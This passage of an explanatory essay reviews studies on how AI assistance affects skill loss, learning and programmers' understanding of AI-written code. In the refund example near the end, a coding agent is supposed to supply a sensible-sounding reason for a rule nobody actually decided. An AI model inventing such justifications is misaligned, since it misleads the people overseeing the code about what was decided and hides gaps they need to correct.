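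Some of the drop from 37.8% to 26.5% may have nothing to do with the software, because the setting also changed between the first and second readings. In the original reports, the radiologists were responsible for real patients and may have known about a cough or an earlier cancer. The later readings used only the images, and no patient was waiting for the result. People may look less carefully under those conditions, whether or not they have used AI.

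The rise from 26.5% to 43.2% doesn't have this problem, since both figures come from study readings. But the radiologists had read the same scans three months earlier. They may have remembered some of them, benefited from the practice or guessed that the researchers were looking for an improvement. There was no comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI and read the scans twice in the same way, so there is no estimate of how much repetition alone would raise the rate.

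The size of the rise suggests that repetition or something else played a part. If the radiologists had only recovered what they lost, the rate would have returned to about 37.8%. It went 5.4 points higher, about a third of the total 16.7-point rise. The original reports may understate what the radiologists could do at the time, for instance if they chose not to mention tiny nodules in routine work. But then the two settings had different standards, and the rate from the original reports is a poor baseline for the later one.

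If the fall and the recovery were both partly real, a recovery within three months would rule out permanent loss. But as with the analyst's unaided score, it wouldn't show whether the radiologists had lost some ability and relearned it, stopped looking for small spots because the software was looking for them, or made less effort.

How quickly performance returns would help separate these explanations. A radiologist who has only been making less effort could do better on the first morning, given a good enough reason. Relearning takes practice, so performance should improve with the number of scans read. A habit of waiting for the software's marks might take longer to break than low effort but less time than relearning. The Polish doctors knew on each unaided day that no box would appear, yet they still found fewer adenomas, so if AI was the cause, the habit lasted at least a day without it.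 Wu and colleagues tested their radiologists only at the beginning and end of the three months, too seldom to show how quickly performance recovered. Weekly tests on new scans, with a comparison group taking the same tests, would show this.

How much a temporary loss of AI matters also depends on how quickly doctors recover their skills. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could suddenly leave doctors without the AI they are used to. Wu and colleagues likewise warn of a vulnerable period when a hospital's software is down. Most such failures last hours or days, so doctors would be working as they did just after they stopped using AI, and the software would be back long before their skills had recovered.

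## Learning a trade with AI at hand

The three radiologists who gave up AI had learned to find small spots in lung scans long before any software helped them, so they were regaining a skill they once had. A trainee who has had the software since her first day has no such skill to regain. Researchers who study never-skilling therefore compare learners who have AI with similar learners who don't, then test both groups without it. Several such experiments have produced conflicting results.

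### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for writing asynchronous programs. These programs can work on one job while another waits, such as for a reply from a server. All the participants used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. After a warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a program that fetched records and dealt with any that were missing.

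Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Both groups then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points in total, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts.

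The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), so the average hand-coder outscored roughly three-quarters of the AI group. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The two-minute gap may understate the time saved, because four hand-coders ran out of time on the second task.

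Both the paper and the company's summary report that the AI group scored 17% lower. But the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. Averages of 50% and 67% would differ by about 4.6 points. A chart in the summary shows the hand-coders' average nearer 65%, which fits the smaller figure. Both 15% and 17% are differences in percentage points. The AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the hand-coders' score.

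Anthropic also describes the participants as "mostly junior", which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Of the 52, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. Some may have started coding at school and still hold junior jobs, but few were beginners. The trial is therefore better evidence about experienced people learning one new tool than about trainees learning a profession. Participants who coded by hand scored higher on average at every level of experience, though the least experienced group was very small.

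The largest gap was on the debugging questions, probably because the hand-coders had more bugs to fix. The median hand-coder ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one. Some of the errors were specific to asynchronous code. If a programmer leaves out the word "await", Python sets up a job but never runs it. The programmer then has to work out from a warning what went wrong, and the quiz included questions on this kind of mistake. The smallest gap was in reading code, which both groups had practised. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

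In two pilot studies on another recruitment platform, 35% and then about 25% of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it, so Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. A later pilot with 20 people found an even larger gap in quiz scores, 1.7 standard deviations, and there the AI group was also significantly faster. Some people coding without AI in that pilot got stuck on ordinary Python, so the main study gave everyone syntax hints.

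### Six ways of using the assistant

The recordings also showed how people in the AI group had worked. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
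| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, much the same as those who coded by hand. This doesn't establish that AI is harmless to people who ask for explanations, because participants weren't randomly assigned to these patterns and each group had only two to seven members. The 86% is the average of two people. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, possibly because they were already struggling and needed more help.

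Random assignment shows that the assistant lowered the group's average, so at least some users learned less than they would have by hand, but it doesn't show which ones. Suppose the 12 high scorers were simply better programmers, who would have averaged 80% without AI. Then the assistant lowered their average by 11 points, and asking for explanations didn't fully prevent the loss. The other 12 would have averaged 54% by hand, so their average fell by 21 points.

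*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the experiment with logic puzzles, has the same problem, because participants chose whether to ask for help. When they later worked unaided, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

In the AI group, some people pasted in the AI's code and others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the typists scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted. Like the people who searched the internet for facts and remembered fewer of them, the typists worked harder without practising what the quiz tested.

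Both groups took the quiz within minutes of finishing, and no one's job depended on knowing Trio. Someone who expected to use the library every day might have read the generated code more carefully. Newer tools could also impair learning more, because a coding agent can do the whole task from a short request, while writing a question for a chat assistant takes some thought.

### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

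The Turkish school trial with GPT-4, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, directly varied the kind of help students received. It consisted of four 90-minute sessions in about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly 1,000 students aged roughly 14 to 17. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

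The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of the answer. The scores are out of 100.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
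|---|---|---|
| Average with textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Effect of the open chatbot | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) |
| Effect of the guided tutor | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 (not significant) |

This 17% is a relative drop, unlike the one in the programming study. The students lost 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, while the programmers lost 15 or more points and over 0.7 standard deviations, an effect nearly four times as large. Headlines that report both as "17%" hide this difference. For students who used the guided tutor, the margin of error makes a loss of more than about 3 points unlikely.

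When Bastani and colleagues gave the open chatbot the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. These mistakes seem to explain little of the students' poorer exam performance, because students did little worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong than on other problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly did worse because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and didn't work through the problems. If so, today's far more accurate models would raise practice scores further without removing the harm.

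The guided tutor in the trial withheld answers but also had access to the correct solutions, so the trial doesn't prove that withholding answers made it safe. The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but didn't help them learn more than a textbook did. Students with the open chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Trainees may likewise overestimate how much an AI has taught them.

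Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, which gave students a reason to copy answers. Workplaces often create the same incentive, since a trainee's manager sees the finished report but not how much the trainee learned from writing it.

The exam came at the end of each session, so it couldn't show whether the loss lasted. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the study of a mathematics platform, covers almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. By the end of that period, the time college students spent learning to do word problems had fallen by 27% relative to graph problems. Ten-year-olds showed no such change.

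When college students later took supervised tests, their odds of getting a word problem right had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have got 60% right would now get about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%, and it doesn't show which students had used AI. But the drop in time didn't occur in supervised tests, where students couldn't use a chatbot, so it is hard to attribute that drop to better teaching or more able students.

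*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 people. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Consultants who did data science with ChatGPT

Professionals can also use AI to do work they were never trained for. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data science tasks that were beyond most of them. The coding task was to clean and combine two sets of customer data in Python, and more than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. One group had ChatGPT and some training in using it. The other had training in using Google and the websites that programmers consult. Each consultant got two of three tasks, with 90 minutes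 for each.

Of the 487 consultants who finished, 260 had ChatGPT and 227 did not. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. Their coding scores came close to those of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI. Wiles and colleagues had chosen tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone, so the consultants had to contribute something.

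Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows of data in Python and how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better than the other. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that lets its wearer lift more without changing their muscles.

The consultants lost their gains when they lost the tool, but they didn't end up worse than people who had never had it. The programmers and school students, by contrast, learned less than their control groups. The difference may be that the consultants without ChatGPT learned very little, since AI can cause never-skilling only if the person would otherwise have learned something. They scored 63 points below the data scientists on the coding task, and people who are that far below the level a task requires may learn little from practice.

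Five questions are also too few to detect a small difference, and some were only loosely related to the tasks. Someone could learn to clean customer data and still not know how to calculate the odds of three heads. Participants didn't answer these questions at the beginning, so the experiment can't show how much either group learned.

### Customer support agents when the AI went down

The best evidence that people can learn a job from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 people who provided customer support by chat for a company that sells business software. They answered questions about payroll, taxes and accounts that customers couldn't get into. The company gradually gave its agents an AI assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

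Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled became no more productive and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six months.

These results all come from agents who were using the assistant, so new agents might have been copying good replies without learning to write them. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages of the assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

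During large outages of the AI assistant, agents who had used it for only a month handled chats hardly any faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for three months were faster even without its help. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, however long they had had access to the assistant.

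The evidence is noisy, because the assistant rarely failed and its failures weren't random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also could judge performance only by the length of each chat, and an agent can end a chat quickly without solving the problem. Chats were 10–15% shorter than before when the assistant was working, but 15–25% shorter when it wasn't. Taken literally, this means that agents did better without the tool than with it, though perhaps the failures happened when customers had simpler questions.

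However, simpler questions should have made all agents faster, including those who ignored the assistant's suggestions and those who had only just started using it. Instead, the gain grew with experience of the assistant and went to the agents who followed its suggestions. Those agents chose to follow them, and may have been keener to learn in general. Still, agents who had merely come to depend on the suggestions should have slowed down without them, and there is no sign that agents did.

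The agents also kept practising by writing many replies themselves. The assistant made no suggestion in about a third of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions it made. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about an assistant that handles the whole conversation while a person watches.

### Other experiments that found gains

Some controlled experiments also favour AI. Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. As with the programmers, participants chose how to use the assistant.

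In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor freely, and others had to read on their own before using it. The tutoring improved learning without making students read less carefully.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people diagnosed the cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on the questions, and AI harmed neither education group. But because the questions covered the same problem, a person could answer them by remembering what the AI had written and still be unable to diagnose the next problem, so the researchers avoid calling the gain "learning".

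Pooling the research doesn't settle whether AI helps or harms learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 people learning to program. The average effect on exam results was slightly positive, at 0.14 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47. Three of the studies let the AI group keep using AI in the exam, so the average mixes assisted and unaided performance. Whether students could use AI in the exam affected the results more than any other factor examined.

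### Why the results differ

The support agents who relied on the suggestions most seem to have learned most, while the programmers who had the AI do the most work learned least. One reason for this difference may be that a suggested reply is an example of the skill itself. If a customer's payroll run fails and the assistant suggests asking what changed since last month, the agent sees a good question just when it is useful and can ask it again next time. The answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show how to reach it. Code is in between because it shows the method, but people can run it without reading it.

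Complete solutions can teach people if they include the steps. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who saw ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. A worked solution probably helps most when someone has already tried the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and others in which attempting problems before seeing a model's response helped students learn.

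Feedback may also matter. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that an agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use this in the next conversation, while a student who copies an answer skips the practice. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, since no study has tested it directly. It fits the programming trial, in which error messages gave the hand-coders feedback that many AI users never saw. It also fits a trial that Fan describes, in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

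But feedback doesn't guarantee better results than ordinary teaching. Students in Turkey whose guided tutor responded to their attempts did no better in the exam than students with textbooks. The teaching available to the comparison group may matter just as much. The Turkish students had course materials designed to teach them, and the programmers had a clear tutorial. It is easier for AI to improve on what support agents had before the assistant arrived, which was short weekly coaching sessions in which managers often just told them to work faster.

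The agents also used AI for months, whereas the programmers had it for about half an hour. The agents' unaided gains were small after one month and clearer after three, so short experiments might miss slow learning. But more time with AI doesn't seem to be enough to produce gains. The decline on the mathematics platform built up over almost three years. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use.

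The studies also tested different things. Researchers measured how fast the support agents did their usual job, whereas the programmers took a quiz on explaining and debugging code and didn't have to write another program. The AI group might have done better at writing one than its quiz scores suggest. The agents might have struggled more with a quiz on why a payroll run fails than their speed suggests, because an agent can learn which reply works without understanding the problem behind it.

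A trial could separate these explanations. An employer could randomly assign new agents to receive complete replies from AI, AI comments on replies they had drafted themselves, or ordinary coaching. It could then switch the AI off for a day after one month, three months and a year, and measure how many problems the agents solved and how well they explained them. Fan proposes a similar programme of research, with AI supplying answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. The Turkish trial is the closest to this among experiments that have randomly assigned different kinds of help, but its students were reviewing schoolwork. Nobody has yet followed beginners through the years it takes to become an accountant or a lawyer, and there would be fewer beginners to study if firms used AI in their place.

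## Whether people understand work that AI produced for them

A programmer with twenty years' experience may be able to write any part of her company's ordering system by hand and still not know how the system calculates refunds. She lacks product understanding of this one program, but she has lost no skill and missed no training, so the tests that researchers gave to pilots, endoscopists and trainees would not detect the gap.

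Programmers used to learn how their code worked mostly by writing it, and many now write little of it. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it. With that increase, someone once responsible for 100 new lines a day would be responsible for over 4,500, which is a lot to read closely in a working day. An AI company is an extreme case, but programmers elsewhere use the same tools.

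### Naur's argument about what programmers produce

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of a problem and of how the program deals with it, and that code and documentation are by-products that record only part of this understanding. Naur called the understanding a "theory", following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone with a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is. They can also add something new without spoiling the design.

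Naur's main example is a compiler that one group of programmers had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. Even so, in several of its major proposals, it overlooked features that the documents discussed at length and would have added patches instead. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without their help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

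In another case, programmers installed and repaired a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. They had worked on it full time since its design, and they relied on their memory and the annotated code to find faults. They couldn't think of any other documentation that would have helped. The customers' own programmers had documentation and training but kept running into problems that the first group solved easily.

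Naur considered a program dead once the team that understands it breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and nobody notices the loss until someone asks for a change. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the understanding from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

The examples don't fully support that last claim. The second compiler group failed to use the right features even though its documents described them. This shows that reading is a poor way to learn a design, but not that the design was impossible to write down. The Finnish accountants who lost their software later worked out part of its method from a manual and old records, although they could also ask its developers. It is easier to accept Naur's more modest point that people who build something know things about it that its readers don't.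 That point also matters more now, because Naur assumed that every program begins with a team that understands it, and there may never have been such a team when an AI system writes the program.

### One change, from request to fault

Suppose the furniture wholesaler gives shops 10% off any order of ten or more chairs. A chair costs $48, so ten cost $432 instead of $480. In March the sales manager asks for a way to cancel part of an order online. The developer in charge of the ordering system passes the request to a coding agent, an AI system that can edit, run and test a program.

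A shop that cancels three of its ten chairs could reasonably get back any of three amounts. The refund is 3 × $48 = $144 at full price, or 3 × $43.20 = $129.60 at the discounted price the shop paid. The wholesaler could also charge full price for the seven remaining chairs, which no longer qualify for the discount, and refund $432 − 7 × $48 = $96. The request includes nothing about discounts, and the agent's code refunds $129.60.

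| Stage | If the developer writes the change | If she delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She looks up how the system stores orders and finds that the discount belongs to the whole order | She may describe the feature without opening a file |
| Writing | She has to pick an amount, and probably asks the sales manager | The code contains an amount, and she may not notice that there was a choice |
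| Testing | She works out some refunds by hand to check the results | The agent writes tests that expect $129.60, and they pass |
| Review and merge (adding the change to the live program) | A colleague asks about the discount, and she explains | She sees tidy code and passing tests, and approves it |
| Fault | She remembers the decision and where she put it | She has to find the rule and work out whether anyone meant it |

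In November an accountant notices that some shops order ten chairs, cancel nine and keep one for $43.20. The discount costs the wholesaler $4.80 per chair, or $2,400 a month at 500 chairs. The developer finds the line responsible in a few minutes and can read it easily, but she can't tell whether somebody decided that shops should keep the discount. Removing it will annoy customers if it was a promise to them, but if nobody thought about it, the company has been giving money away since March. The tests don't help, because they only check that the code still behaves as it did when they were written.

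A careful reviewer might have caught this, and a good AI agent might have asked about it. A tired programmer might have missed it too, but anyone writing the refund line by hand has to choose an amount, whereas a reviewer can approve the line without realising there was a choice to make.

AI-written code can be hard to understand even though it is rarely obscure. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 591 changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. Over 90% of the Python constructs in them were basic, and less than 1% were at the most advanced level. Human programmers' changes had a broadly similar mix. Someone can understand every line of such code and still not know why it calculates a particular result, such as a refund of $129.60.

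### Cognitive debt

The refund rule is a small piece of cognitive debt, the gap that builds up when a system changes faster than its makers' understanding of it. One unexplained rule does little harm. But if the agent makes 40 changes a month and the team understands only 30 of them, after a year there are 120 changes that nobody can explain, and some of them will affect each other.

The term "cognitive debt" plays on "technical debt", the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shipping immature code early creates later. Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" in a 2025 study of essay writing. By October of that year, the developer Simon Højberg was applying it to code, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted on his blog. Højberg complained that people only skimmed the AI-written code they submitted, which made the colleagues who reviewed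 it the first check on quality instead of one of the last.

The term spread in February 2026 with a blog post by the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey. A longer version, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), describes a student team building a software product for an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The case is a good illustration, but student projects fell apart in similar ways long before AI, and there was no other team to compare this one with.

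Storey treats cognitive debt as belonging to a team, since no single person has ever understood a whole large system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) applies the idea to individuals as well, and measures the gap in their understanding against what they need to understand for their present or future work. This addition is useful because it means that people don't incur a debt by not understanding a program nobody will ever change.

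Willison has described having AI add whole features to some of his projects without reading the code. This worked surprisingly well until he began to get lost in the projects. Each new feature became harder to think about, and eventually he couldn't decide with confidence what to do next. He doesn't think this always matters. If code only fetches data and prints it in a standard format, he can guess how it works and glance at it to check. He thinks it becomes a problem when he no longer understands how the core of an application works. *Vibe Coding*, a review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), adopts a distinction that Willison drew in 2025. Someone who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is using AI as a typing assistant, even if it wrote all of them, while "vibe coding" means accepting code based on how it runs.

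In a 2026 talk summarised by Willison, Geoffrey Litt argues that understanding AI-written code is useful even when the code contains no mistakes. People use the concepts they already have to think up the next step, so someone who doesn't know how a program works can contribute little to decisions about how to develop it. For example, a developer who knows that discounts apply to whole orders might suggest letting shops replace cancelled chairs with tables and keep the discount. A developer who doesn't know this can still ask the agent for ideas, but is poorly equipped to choose between them.

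These reports come from experienced programmers, and many others agree with them. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found repeated accounts of people losing their understanding of code even though it worked and passed its tests. But they searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were bound to find people who were worried. The review lists what can go wrong but doesn't show how often it does.

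### Testing programmers on code they accepted

Few experiments have tested whether people understand the code that AI wrote for them. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial answered questions about a library, which tested their general skill rather than their understanding of the AI's code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) checked an earlier survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested participants on their own code.

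Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers didn't mention that a test would follow. They then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them with the code on screen.

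| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had made with the chatbot less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than a stranger's code. In the researchers' statistical model, they needed about 22% less time per error in their handwritten code than in the code made with the chatbot. That estimate is imprecise (p = 0.043), and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

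The chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing but added half a minute of searching, so it would take about 20 such searches to use up the time saved. The missed errors are more serious. With four errors in each program, the gap of 8.5 percentage points means one more missed error for every three people, and in the wholesaler's system that might be the refund error.

Writing code by hand helped partly because participants remembered it. They attributed 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten code to remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. They took the test in the same session, so the advantage might shrink over the following months as they forgot both programs. Some of what they remembered was useful knowledge, though. Five said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming. One participant, by contrast, described reviewing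 the chatbot's work as "tests pass, zap, done".

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, had a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own page and could see only the pieces of code shown in the questions.

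| Question | Agent | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so students who used the agent could barely recognise their own code. This isn't very important, because a working programmer can open the file. The gap between the groups in knowing what a piece of code is for is more troubling, since the students could see the code and still didn't know. But both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, which is a large part of what a person in charge of a program needs to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest those questions may have been too easy.

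The students next had to add features to their page, this time all using the limited chatbot. The agent group did about 4 percentage points better, with a margin of error from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The agent group had started from more complete pages, and Balepur and colleagues calculate that this advantage roughly cancelled out the harm from understanding less. The calculation is plausible, but it depends on comparing students whose first pages were equally good, and students who got that far without the agent were probably better programmers to begin with.

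Oertel and colleagues also describe two smaller studies. In one, 15 people working on an existing program got more done with an AI assistant but understood the program no better. In the other, 21 people showed no major difference in understanding with and without AI. The four studies tested 125 people in total, and the two larger ones used small exercises and models well behind the current ones. Nobody has tested how well a team understands a system that agents have been changing for a year. A better model needs less correction, so its users may learn even less about the code, but it may also write code closer to what they expect, which would make the code easier to follow.

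### The essay study

The best-known evidence outside programming is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Kosmyna and colleagues released in 2025. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with an AI chatbot, one with a search engine and one with neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had written unaided were given it.

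The chatbot users felt the least ownership of their essays. The more outside help people had, the less coordination the recordings showed between areas of the brain. After the first session, 83% of the chatbot users (15 of 18) couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written, Margondai and colleagues report.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) identify several problems with the study in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the paper doesn't make clear how it corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. The analysis also counts connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them didn't necessarily have less brain activity. The results and discussion sections contradict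 each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

The quoting result is more reliable than the brain recordings, because the chatbot group did significantly worse than both of the others. But the search-engine group quoted as well as the people who wrote unaided, and Stanković and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the idea that more delegation means more cognitive debt. It fits the simpler explanation that people remember sentences they composed themselves. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a sentence shows much about understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues had asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the answers.

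A manager who can't quote a report that AI drafted for her is therefore no worse off than one whose assistant drafted it. But she does need to be able to defend its conclusion when a director objects, and the essay study doesn't show whether she could.

### Libraries and colleagues' code

Storey accepts that programmers have never understood all the code they depend on. They use libraries that other people wrote, copy solutions from websites and inherit systems from colleagues who left years ago. But Storey says the gap in their understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

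The reply works well for libraries. According to a commentary on Naur's paper from Embedded Artistry, a website about programming devices, a programmer needs no mental model of a library that someone else maintains. The library's maintainers supply the understanding, much as the makers of a compiler do. But the developer is the only maintainer of the wholesaler's refund code.

A colleague's code is a closer comparison. While the colleague is around, the team still understands the code, because somebody can ask him. After he leaves, his code is in much the same state as code that an agent wrote last week. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues thinks the agent's code is in a worse state, since a departing engineer leaves notes and messages, while an agent's knowledge disappears at the end of a session. But a company can save the whole session, including the request, the plan and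 every test the agent ran, which is more than most engineers leave. In the refund case, the record would at least show that nobody had mentioned discounts.

Companies have also long known that inherited code is expensive to change, so AI-written code's resemblance to it isn't very reassuring. In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani (2026) says he would happily delegate routine code or a script he will never look at again. He sensibly wants someone to understand the rest, because code crashes, a plausible answer may be wrong, and a security review may require changes to the whole structure. Agents can now make many such repairs themselves, so crashes are a weaker reason to understand the code than they used to be. But agents can't decide whether shops should keep their discount, because that isn't a question about the code.

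### Explanations on request

The other reply is that a programmer who wants to know how something works can ask the AI. Unlike a colleague, it is always available and can explain the same function as many times as the programmer needs. It can also adapt the explanation. Willison once had an image model turn a new feature of one of his tools into a comic strip, though he didn't think the result was good enough to publish.

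An AI can explain code only as well as it understands it, and *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code. Explaining why code works a certain way is harder than explaining what it does. If the developer asks in November why the refund is $129.60, the agent can describe the calculation correctly. It can also give a sensible reason, such as fairness to the customer, even though nobody had that reason in March. A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues considers an invented reason worse than an admission of ignorance, because it hides that the company never made the decision.

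People also have to understand the explanation. In Balepur's experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as the 25 who pasted in the task's requirements (65%). As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, people chose whether to ask for an explanation, so these six may have asked because they were already confused.

Storey worries that generated documentation gives a team the appearance of understanding and makes the debt harder to see. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool that leads people along a path through the needs of a system's users, its design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops and flags those that are out of date, but people choose what matters and write the account themselves. If Naur is right, the person who writes the tour will learn more than those who follow it.

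A company could find out whether explanations are enough by drawing lots for how its programmers handle each change:

| Condition | How the code gets written | What the programmer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Author | By hand | Submits it for review |
| Approver | By an agent | Gives it an ordinary review |
| Reader | By an agent | Spends the time saved studying the code alone |
| Questioner | By an agent | Spends the time saved asking the agent about the code |

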